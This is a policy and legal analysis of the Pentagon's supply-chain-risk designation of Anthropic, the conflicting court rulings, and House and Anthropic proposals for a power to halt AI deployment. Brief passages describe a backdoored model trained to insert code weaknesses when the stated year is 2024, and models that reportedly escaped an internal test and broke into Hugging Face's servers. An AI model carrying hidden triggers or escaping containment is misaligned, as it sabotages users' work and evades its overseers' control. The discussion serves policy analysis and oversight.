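| Invention Secrecy Act | A patent application that would reveal a sensitive invention | The invention in the application | Only if the release would disclose the invention | Developers can avoid it by not seeking a patent |
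| Atomic Energy Act | Information about nuclear weapons or their materials | Restricted data | Only if the release would disclose such data | First Amendment limits; a filter may be enough |

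## How far does the Pentagon's power as a customer reach?

The Pentagon can stop buying a developer's AI models and make its contractors keep them out of military systems, but it cannot stop the developer from selling the same models to civilians. It used these powers against Anthropic in early 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon broke the law. Neither ruling restricts Anthropic's civilian sales.

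### What a large customer can get

A buyer can change a product through its terms of purchase. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work that no regulation required Anthropic to offer. Claude Gov's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

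The Pentagon also controls access to its classified networks. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before receiving clearance for top secret projects. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they install it on military systems, so a developer that wants this business has to build models that pass. The business can be large; in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

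A supplier can set terms too. Anthropic's contracts banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The company had no technical way to enforce those bans on military systems and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it relied on the Pentagon to comply.

### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

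Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

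The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add limits of its own. It also worried that a commander could hardly depend on getting a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic had offered exceptions to its bans, but only if officials called the company for permission in real time.

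Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth delivered his ultimatum to Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. Amodei publicly refused the new terms on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. He added that no business working with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

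That last instruction could have done the most damage. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells access to its models, and it also works for the military. If Hegseth could have made Amazon choose between Anthropic and the military, he might have crippled Anthropic's civilian business without regulating its models. But no statute gave him this power, as government lawyers later conceded in court. Hegseth still had not withdrawn the instruction by late August, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

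### The two statutes

The formal designations were narrower than Hegseth's post. He signed them on 3 March under two procurement laws that officials had rarely used. An analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one earlier use on the public record, from September 2025.

Congress passed the older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, at the end of 2010 to cover the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Hegseth used section 4713 of the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That section covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate technology that an agency buys, so officials do not have to call the supplier an adversary.

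| | Section 3252 (title 10) | Section 4713 (title 41) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that officials must find | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may sabotage or otherwise manipulate technology the agency buys |
| Other required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the company | None in the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Notice and 30 days to reply, except in urgent cases |
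| Whom the exclusion binds | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work on its national security systems | The agency that makes the finding, and contractors in their work for it |
| Where a company can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |
| Status in late November 2026 | Blocked | In force |

Other provisions of the 2018 Act let officials exclude a supplier more widely, potentially from all federal contracts. Neither law lets the Pentagon forbid a contractor to use Claude in work unrelated to the government, and neither applies to ordinary customers.

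Anthropic had to sue twice because the laws send challenges to different courts. The 2018 Act gives a company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed there and in a federal trial court in California on 9 March.

### Retaliation, according to the California court

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Michael called her decision "a disgrace", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

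Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Her main evidence was the Pentagon's four-page justification, in which Michael wrote that Anthropic's risk level had risen during the negotiations, partly because the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth's post had also attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric".

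The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly, but Lin was not persuaded. Anthropic's two bans had been in place for two years while the Pentagon cleared the company for secret work and praised its product. The Pentagon's records contained no supply chain concern about the company until after the dispute became public. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

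Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first. Unless the matter is urgent, the Fifth Amendment generally requires this before the government labels a domestic company a security risk and bars it from contracts. She saw no urgency, and thought Anthropic could easily have corrected a basic misunderstanding about how its technology worked.

Her remaining objections concerned section 3252, which she read as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Congress had required officials to explain what less intrusive measures they had considered, and Hegseth's letters to its committees did not do so.

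Anthropic cited *Youngstown*, the steel mills case, to argue that Trump had no authority to tell every agency to stop using its products, but Lin held that it had not shown this. Her ruling therefore rests on the government's motive and methods. MeriTalk noted that it leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

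### Deference in Washington

By contrast, three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered it. They accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported. But they described this as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", and weighed it against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

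On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude posed a risk the statute covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In his view, balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, and Hegseth had not exceeded any limit in the Act or the Constitution.

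Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic fitted the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. According to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the definition. This must be an error for "did not", since the argument as written would support the majority.

The courts disagreed partly because the statutes are worded differently. Lin doubted that an American company in a contract dispute could be an "adversary", but that doubt matters less under a law that covers "any person". The wording cannot explain why the courts disagreed about the Constitution, however. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, about the same company and after the same quarrel, yet only Lin found that he had violated the First and Fifth Amendments.

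The majority's acceptance of the Pentagon's haste is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's own timetable. The 2018 Act lets an agency act before it hears from the company if there is an urgent national security interest. Yet Hegseth wanted Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit that it received the formal determination on 19 March, 16 days after Hegseth signed it. There may be a good reason to phase out a risky product slowly, since soldiers may depend on it, but that does not explain why the company could not have had a few weeks to answer the charges.

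On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, but the conflict with Lin's decision gives the judges another reason to rehear this one.

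Lin's decision could also be overturned. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bind the judges who would hear an appeal from her court, because California is in a different federal circuit. But those judges had already paused an appeal over her March order to wait for the ruling, and the government can now cite it to them.

### Is a supplier that can alter its model a security risk?

The government first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that the company could do either. Anthropic's role ends when it hands over a model, which then runs as a fixed copy on systems the company cannot enter. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic would have to train a new model and persuade the Pentagon to install it.

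The government's fallback argument about those new models was better. A developer could secretly train the next version to behave badly in certain situations, and nobody can find such a flaw by reading the model's weights. Anthropic's own researchers gave this worry some support in 2024. They trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the judges at the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May were also interested in the "black box" nature of AI.

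The problem with this argument is that it applies to every AI developer. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other black box model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic. Officials cited the public quarrel and an Anthropic executive who had questioned Claude's use in a particular military operation. Anthropic did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

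Distrust of a supplier is a good reason not to buy from it. According to Lawfare's analysis of the two statutes, Claude does raise some real concerns for the government about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier. But a supplier that announces its objections in advance does not look much like a saboteur, who would have good reason to sign the contract and keep quiet. The Pentagon also seems not to have greatly feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and the NSA, which is part of his department, used Anthropic's Mythos models after he designated the company.

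Critics add that Congress wrote the older law, section 3252, for a different problem. A second article in Lawfare traces the law to a foreign intelligence service's use of malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". This argument is strong for section 3252 but weaker for section 4713, where "any person" plainly includes Americans. Anthropic's better argument on section 4713 is that sabotage and malicious tampering involve bad intent, which the Pentagon never showed.

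Just Security suggests that courts should defer to a military judgment that Claude is unfit for sensitive work, but not to a designation that punishes a company for its advocacy. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply when officials have both motives, as they may have had here. If judges defer whenever there is a plausible security reason, a Secretary can punish a critic as long as his staff put such a reason in writing. The trade group CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling is too broad and leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

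### What the designation cost Anthropic

Anthropic warned Lin that it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon if all the measures took effect. It estimated its total loss for 2026 at several billion dollars. Anthropic made these forecasts while asking for a court order, but the government offered no evidence against them.

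The losses by then were smaller. Several departments, including State and the Treasury, stopped using Claude within days of Trump's order. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. It is less clear how many of Anthropic's own federal contracts ended. The Clearinghouse says that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, but government lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

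Government lawyers also pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight, because her March order had blocked most of the measures by then. Her reasoning is fair for Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. But the section 4713 designation stayed in force throughout, so the growth suggests that a company with so many civilian customers can survive losing the Pentagon's business, though a developer that depended on defence work might not.

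The designation may deter customers it does not legally bind. A contractor can lawfully use Claude to answer civilian shoppers' questions while keeping it out of military projects, but it must then prove that the two are separate. This is hard if its programmers have used Claude to write code that ends up in both. Trade associations told Lin that their members faced a "compliance crisis" over such products, and described contractors' burdens to the D.C. Circuit in TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026). After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Stopping may be the cheapest choice for a company that earns far more from the Pentagon than it saves by using Claude. No public figures show how many contractors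 have stopped.

The Pentagon did not get the terms it wanted from Anthropic, but other developers have seen what can happen to a company that refuses. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater".

The designation does not appear to have changed what Anthropic released or when. The company had its own safety reasons for holding back Mythos Preview, and it released Fable 5 to the public three months after the designation, which did not keep any civilian customer from using the model. A Commerce Department export order later forced Fable 5 off the market. Rozenshtein reported that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out.

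## What would a lawful power to halt deployment require?

Halting deployment lawfully would require a new statute, because no existing law gives officials a general power over AI releases. The statute would have to let developers contest an order. If courts treat AI models as speech, it would also have to meet much stricter rules. Two bills in the House of Representatives would create such a power, and Anthropic has circulated a draft of a third. The three proposals differ most on whether an official or a judge would decide whether to halt a deployment, and on how soon a developer could go to court.

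### What Congress would have to decide

Congress would have to settle what triggers the power, who uses it, what evidence they need, how long an order lasts, what happens if the government does nothing, and who reviews the decision.

The trigger for a halt could be a capability, an incident or a risk. A capability such as skill at hacking is the easiest to test for, but a law based on it would also apply to models with good safeguards. An incident is easier to prove than a risk, but officials have to wait for one to happen. If the trigger is a risk, they can act before anyone is hurt, but they have to predict what users, or the model itself, will do.

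According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, all current American bills define catastrophic risk by high thresholds of harm, such as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union also counts disrupted infrastructure and violations of rights. A model that could cut off one town's water for a week might therefore concern European regulators but fall below the American thresholds.

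What the law allows when the government has not acted determines who is harmed by delay. Under licensing, a slow agency keeps a model off the market. If officials only have a power to stop releases, the developer can go ahead unless they use it, so a dangerous model can be released before they act. Both House bills and Anthropic's draft take the second approach, so none of them would create a licensing system for models.

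Mark and Scher argue for licensing, which would require a developer to get approval before training a model, publishing its weights or offering remote access to it. Their examples are aircraft, medicines and nuclear reactors. A reactor's builder needs one permit for construction and another for operation. Under licensing, the developer, which knows the most about the model, would have to show that the model is safe. Mark and Scher point out that governments usually regulate after a disaster. The Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, was set up after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that people might not get the chance to learn from a first disaster caused by a system smarter than they are.

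They accept that agency procedures may be too slow for AI. This is a serious weakness. The most advanced models of April 2026 had rivals within a month, so a licensing office that took a year to review each model would mostly approve obsolete products.

### Proposals from June to October 2026

Days before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models off the market, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if an outside assessment found its risks unacceptable. Rozenshtein reported that Amodei also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company was then fighting the Pentagon in court and preparing to sell shares to the public.

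The Center for American Progress thinks Congress may need to give the President a temporary power to restrict models, including those with published weights. It wants mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to override the President, whichever law he relies on. The President could veto an override, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law in the normal way. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution.

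On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act to get comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* lists reporting duties, compulsory outside audits and civil penalties among its main provisions. The draft would also have overridden certain state AI laws. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal proposal yet on frontier AI safety but thought that overriding state laws made it harmful overall. Many observers expected it to fail in committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

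On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which he had developed with Trahan. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the core of the June draft without the sections on jobs and research. The essay adds that the duty to disclose now comes with "a big stick", which suggests the power to halt a model was new.

The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the training, internal use or deployment of a frontier model. The order could therefore cover models that companies keep for themselves, which the current notice period does not. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside evaluator. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter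 to the Secretary.

Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) dates from the same day. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their models, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, order them to do so after certain incidents. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither bill gives the NSA decision-making power of its own.

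Anthropic's draft became public on 16 October. Reuters, citing Politico, reported in *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) that company representatives had been showing it to members of Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, found no mention of Anthropic in the draft's 37 pages and could not confirm who wrote it. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, then settled the question of its origin by defending the text as a translation of the company's policy ideas into legislative language.

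| | Frontier Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "present or impending" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | An incident that has already happened, such as loss of control | An imminent risk of harm on the same scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | A federal court in Washington, at Commerce's request |
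| Evidence | A preliminary determination at first; a written finding after that | A determination that an incident has occurred | A detailed case by Commerce, which gets no deference |
| Length of an order | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | No limit in the text | 45 days at first |
| If the government does nothing | The developer can release; an existing order expires | The developer can release; an existing order continues | The developer can release |
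| Review | A hearing at Commerce; a court only after a final order | A petition to the Secretary; the D.C. Circuit | The court decides from the start |
| Status | H.R. 9925, in committee | H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July | No sponsor or bill number |

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, and supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

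### What counts as imminent?

The Frontier Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". On this wording, the risk must be imminent, but the disaster could be years away. A model sold to the public that could help a terrorist make a pathogen arguably presents such a risk already, even if nobody is planning an attack. The Secretary would therefore have far more freedom than the word "imminent" suggests.

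The dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how the rest of the definition might work. A model's help with a cyber weapon counts only if that help is "not publicly available". Anthropic could have pointed out, as it did in June, that rival models on public sale found the same software flaws. But another clause, which excuses information that people can find elsewhere, does not cover information they can get only from another AI model. Commerce would have used that clause to argue that the rival models were irrelevant. Under either reading, the department would have had to explain how one bypass of Fable's safeguards could contribute to a billion-dollar disaster, which Howard Lutnick's letter to the company did not do.

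Lieu's bill, by contrast, requires an incident, so officials could not use it to stop the first release of a model that had behaved well so far, however dangerous its capabilities. Yet the incident can be minor. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes a model pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend, and the bill sets no minimum level of harm. The only safeguard is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

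The bill also excludes anything that happens during "structured testing". OpenAI could have argued that this exclusion applied in July, when its models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. The better interpretation is that the test ended once the models got out, but the bill does not make this explicit. The bill also may not cover developers that only publish weights, because it applies to companies that offer their models through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from them.

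### Forty-five days without a judge

Suppose the Frontier Act were law and the Secretary served a provisional order on a developer on 1 March 2027. Before doing so, the Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip that step if the danger were too imminent to wait, and the order would take effect at once.

The developer would have until 11 March to apply for a hearing. If it applied on 2 March, the Secretary would have until 1 April to decide. He would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order, and give the developer everything he had relied on. The provisional order would lapse seven days after his decision, on 8 April, unless he replaced it with a final order, which could last 90 days. If he never ruled on the application, the provisional order would lapse on 15 April, its 45th day.

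The developer could challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, but could challenge a provisional order only by claiming that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, no court would review whether he had been right to issue it. A Secretary could therefore repeat Commerce's June controls on Anthropic, which lasted 18 days, and keep them in place more than twice as long without having to defend his evidence to a judge. He could not issue a second provisional order for the same conduct unless the facts had materially changed.

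In other respects the bill would give the developer much more than Anthropic got. An order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. Congress would receive a copy within three days, and the Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary.

The developer's right to see the evidence could be a problem for the intelligence agencies, because the NSA's benchmark is classified and this provision makes no exception for classified material. The Secretary could show the results to company staff with security clearances, or build a case without using the results. If a company had no cleared staff, officials might have to choose between revealing a secret test and dropping their best evidence.

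The Frontier Act would also be the only way for any part of the federal government, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not use other laws to get round these procedures. An export control order issued on that ground would be unenforceable. Officials could still restrict a model on other grounds. Lutnick wrote in his letter that foreign military intelligence might use Anthropic's models, and a future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that he was not acting on a catastrophic risk.

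### Anthropic's draft and its critics

Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would need a court order to halt a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports an objection from Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge who had just found an imminent risk of mass casualties would be unlikely to ignore that harm, but only the developer's lawyers could quote a list of harms from the statute.

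The evaluators would not need a licence, so they would be a weaker check than those in the Frontier Act. Bullock, whom Hashim quotes, predicts that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

The draft is also narrower than Amodei's proposal. In June he wanted the government to be able to act on "unacceptable risks", but his company's draft requires an imminent catastrophe. Hashim suspects that the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic made the company more interested in protecting itself. Cimino's explanation is that a power to halt models is substantial and Congress should guard it against abuse. He compares the draft with the laws on workplace and chemical hazards, which let officials ask a court for emergency relief.

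Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, while workplace dangers are ordinary in scale. He wants officials to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, subject to a quick challenge in court. He adds that even the workplace safety law lets a judge issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer. Anthropic could partly answer this criticism by adding an equivalent provision to its bill.

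According to Cimino, Anthropic's draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers, which undermines the draft's purpose. A Commerce Secretary has little reason to spend weeks convincing a sceptical judge if a letter sent on Friday can take a company's model offline that night. The new court procedure might therefore go unused, and Anthropic would still be exposed to the power that hurt it in June. The Frontier Act would protect Anthropic better on this point than Anthropic's draft would.

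Calvin argues that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. He has a good case regarding the states, because the draft would stop their legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. The Frontier Act would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports but has no equivalent ban. Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino said the new wording would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down.

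### Are a model's weights speech?

A developer ordered to halt a model would probably invoke the First Amendment. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of encryption software. The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper describing it. A federal trial judge ruled in 1996 that his source code was speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit decided in his favour in 1999. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's opinion, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

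*Bernstein* therefore binds no court, but *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which held that the First Amendment protects source code, binds courts in the four states of the Sixth Circuit. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his students. The court held that the government may still regulate what code does if it can show that the danger is real, not conjectural. It sent the case back without deciding whether the government had shown such a danger.

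Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They rely on the difference between source code, which programmers read, and object code, which only instructs a machine. They suggest that the Ninth Circuit rejected protection for object code, but the *Bernstein* panel expressly left that question open. The distinction still makes sense for weights, which no one can read.

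*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) supports the contrary view. In that case, about a program for unlocking DVDs, the Second Circuit held that code can be speech even if few people can read it, and remarked that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel. Researchers publish weights so that others can study them, which is a way of communicating. A developer could also compare its choices about what a model should say to those of a newspaper editor. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised protection for similar choices that social media companies make when they arrange users' posts.

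The Second Circuit still upheld a ban on posting the DVD program, because the ban targeted the program's ability to break copy protection. Even if weights are speech, the government would have a reasonable chance of defending an order based on a model's ability to break into networks. It would have more trouble defending an order based on the ideas in a model's answers.

Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect text that people produce with a model, as their own speech, although the model has no rights of its own. In an early ruling in May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. If courts do protect such output, users could object that an order to halt a model takes a writing tool from millions of people because a few might misuse it.

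### When a licence becomes a prior restraint

A prior restraint is an official order that forbids speech before it happens. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the government stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher think that a rule making AI research secret would be a classic prior restraint, which the government could defend only by proving an immediate and irreparable threat.

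They expect courts to treat rules on releasing models more leniently, as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a licensing scheme with procedures to prevent abuse. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which a cinema owner challenged a state board that approved films before anyone could show them. The Supreme Court allowed such a board only if it quickly approved the film or went to court, it bore the burden of proof, and the court ruled promptly. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court was less strict about permits unrelated to the content of speech, but officials still need clear standards and a court must be able to review their decisions.

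Anthropic's draft comes closest to the *Freedman* rules because Commerce has to go to court before it can halt anything. The Frontier Act is the most vulnerable to challenge because its provisional orders can halt deployment for 45 days before a judge looks at the evidence, and even a final order stands unless the developer can show that it was arbitrary or unlawful. Under Lieu's bill the developer can go to the D.C. Circuit at once, but the bill sets no deadline for a ruling and no end date for the order. These differences would matter little if courts agreed with Mark and Scher that weights are not speech.

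The Frontier Act's exception for constitutional claims may also be too narrow, because it covers only claims that the law itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A developer might accept that the law is valid but argue that the Secretary used it to punish the company for criticizing him. Anthropic won its California case against the Pentagon on an argument of that kind. A judge might hear the developer early despite the wording, since judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the Act.

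### What due process requires

The Fifth Amendment requires the federal government to follow fair procedures before it takes someone's property. Mark and Scher discuss the equivalent rule for states, in the Fourteenth Amendment, and consider the risk to AI regulation negligible if Congress is careful. They advise Congress to specify what right a developer has to build or release a model, and when that right begins. Someone still waiting for a licence usually has a weaker claim to a hearing than someone whose business the government has shut down. A power to halt models already on sale therefore needs more procedure than a rule that developers must apply for a licence first.

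In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. A 1977 law let federal inspectors close a surface mine immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. Mining companies complained that they had no chance to respond beforehand, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). The Court noted that a company could ask for temporary relief, get an answer within five days and then go to court.

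Lieu's bill follows a similar timetable. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and he has five days to reply. His silence counts as a refusal. The Frontier Act is slower, giving the Secretary 30 days to decide after a company applies for a hearing, or 14 if it only asks him to lift the order. A court might accept that delay for a danger on the scale the Frontier Act describes, but the mining law shows that Congress can require a faster answer while still letting the government act before a hearing.

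### The case against, and the replies

Opponents of licensing argue that it favours large firms, because a compliance department costs a start-up a far greater share of its income. The Frontier Act tries to avoid this by requiring outside evaluators only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But a smaller company can also build a dangerous model, and officials would know less about it. Commerce could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power. Anthropic's draft would start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Frontier Act's figure. An emergency order would also hurt smaller firms more, since few could survive 45 days without their main product.

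A halt can also slow the people who defend computer networks, as it did when the June export order cut parts of the NSA off from Mythos 5. A better law could reduce this harm. The Frontier Act lets the Secretary restrict a model for particular users or purposes, so he could withdraw it from the public but let hospitals and software makers keep using it. The Act does not require him to consider this, and an official in a hurry may prefer the simplest order. Even a careful order does some harm to defense if attackers already have a rival model with the same skills.

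The objection about foreign developers is harder to answer. If the US government halts an American model, customers and attackers can use a Chinese one instead. The Frontier Act applies to developers in "foreign commerce", and its orders extend to models later trained largely on a halted model's outputs, but a Chinese laboratory would have little reason to obey them.

Supporters can reply that a halt is most useful while an American model is ahead of its foreign rivals, because defenders can use the time to repair their systems. This justifies a short order much better than a long one, since once foreign models catch up, keeping the American one off the market mainly hurts its developer. A Secretary renewing an order under the Frontier Act would have to make a new finding based on the facts at that time, so the developer could make this argument every 90 days.

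The most troubling objection is that a president could use the power against companies he dislikes. The Center for American Progress, which supports a temporary power, gives the example of a president who holds back one company's model but allows the release of a model from a competitor in which his family has invested. Both House bills would give the decision to a cabinet secretary, whom the President can dismiss. The Frontier Act would also create an Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Secretary could overrule that official.

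The reply is that presidents already have such a power in practice, through export law, with fewer checks. Three days after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, while the controls were still in force, Rozenshtein argued that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress must set standards and define a process. Under the Frontier Act, an official who halted a deployment would have to give reasons, tell Congress and eventually defend the decision before a judge, which would make a grudge harder to hide.

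Eventual court review is a weak safeguard because an order can do most of its damage in the first few weeks. Congress could keep the Secretary's power to act at once and require a court hearing within, say, seven days. The model would stay offline while the judge heard the evidence, so the public would lose no protection if the danger were real.
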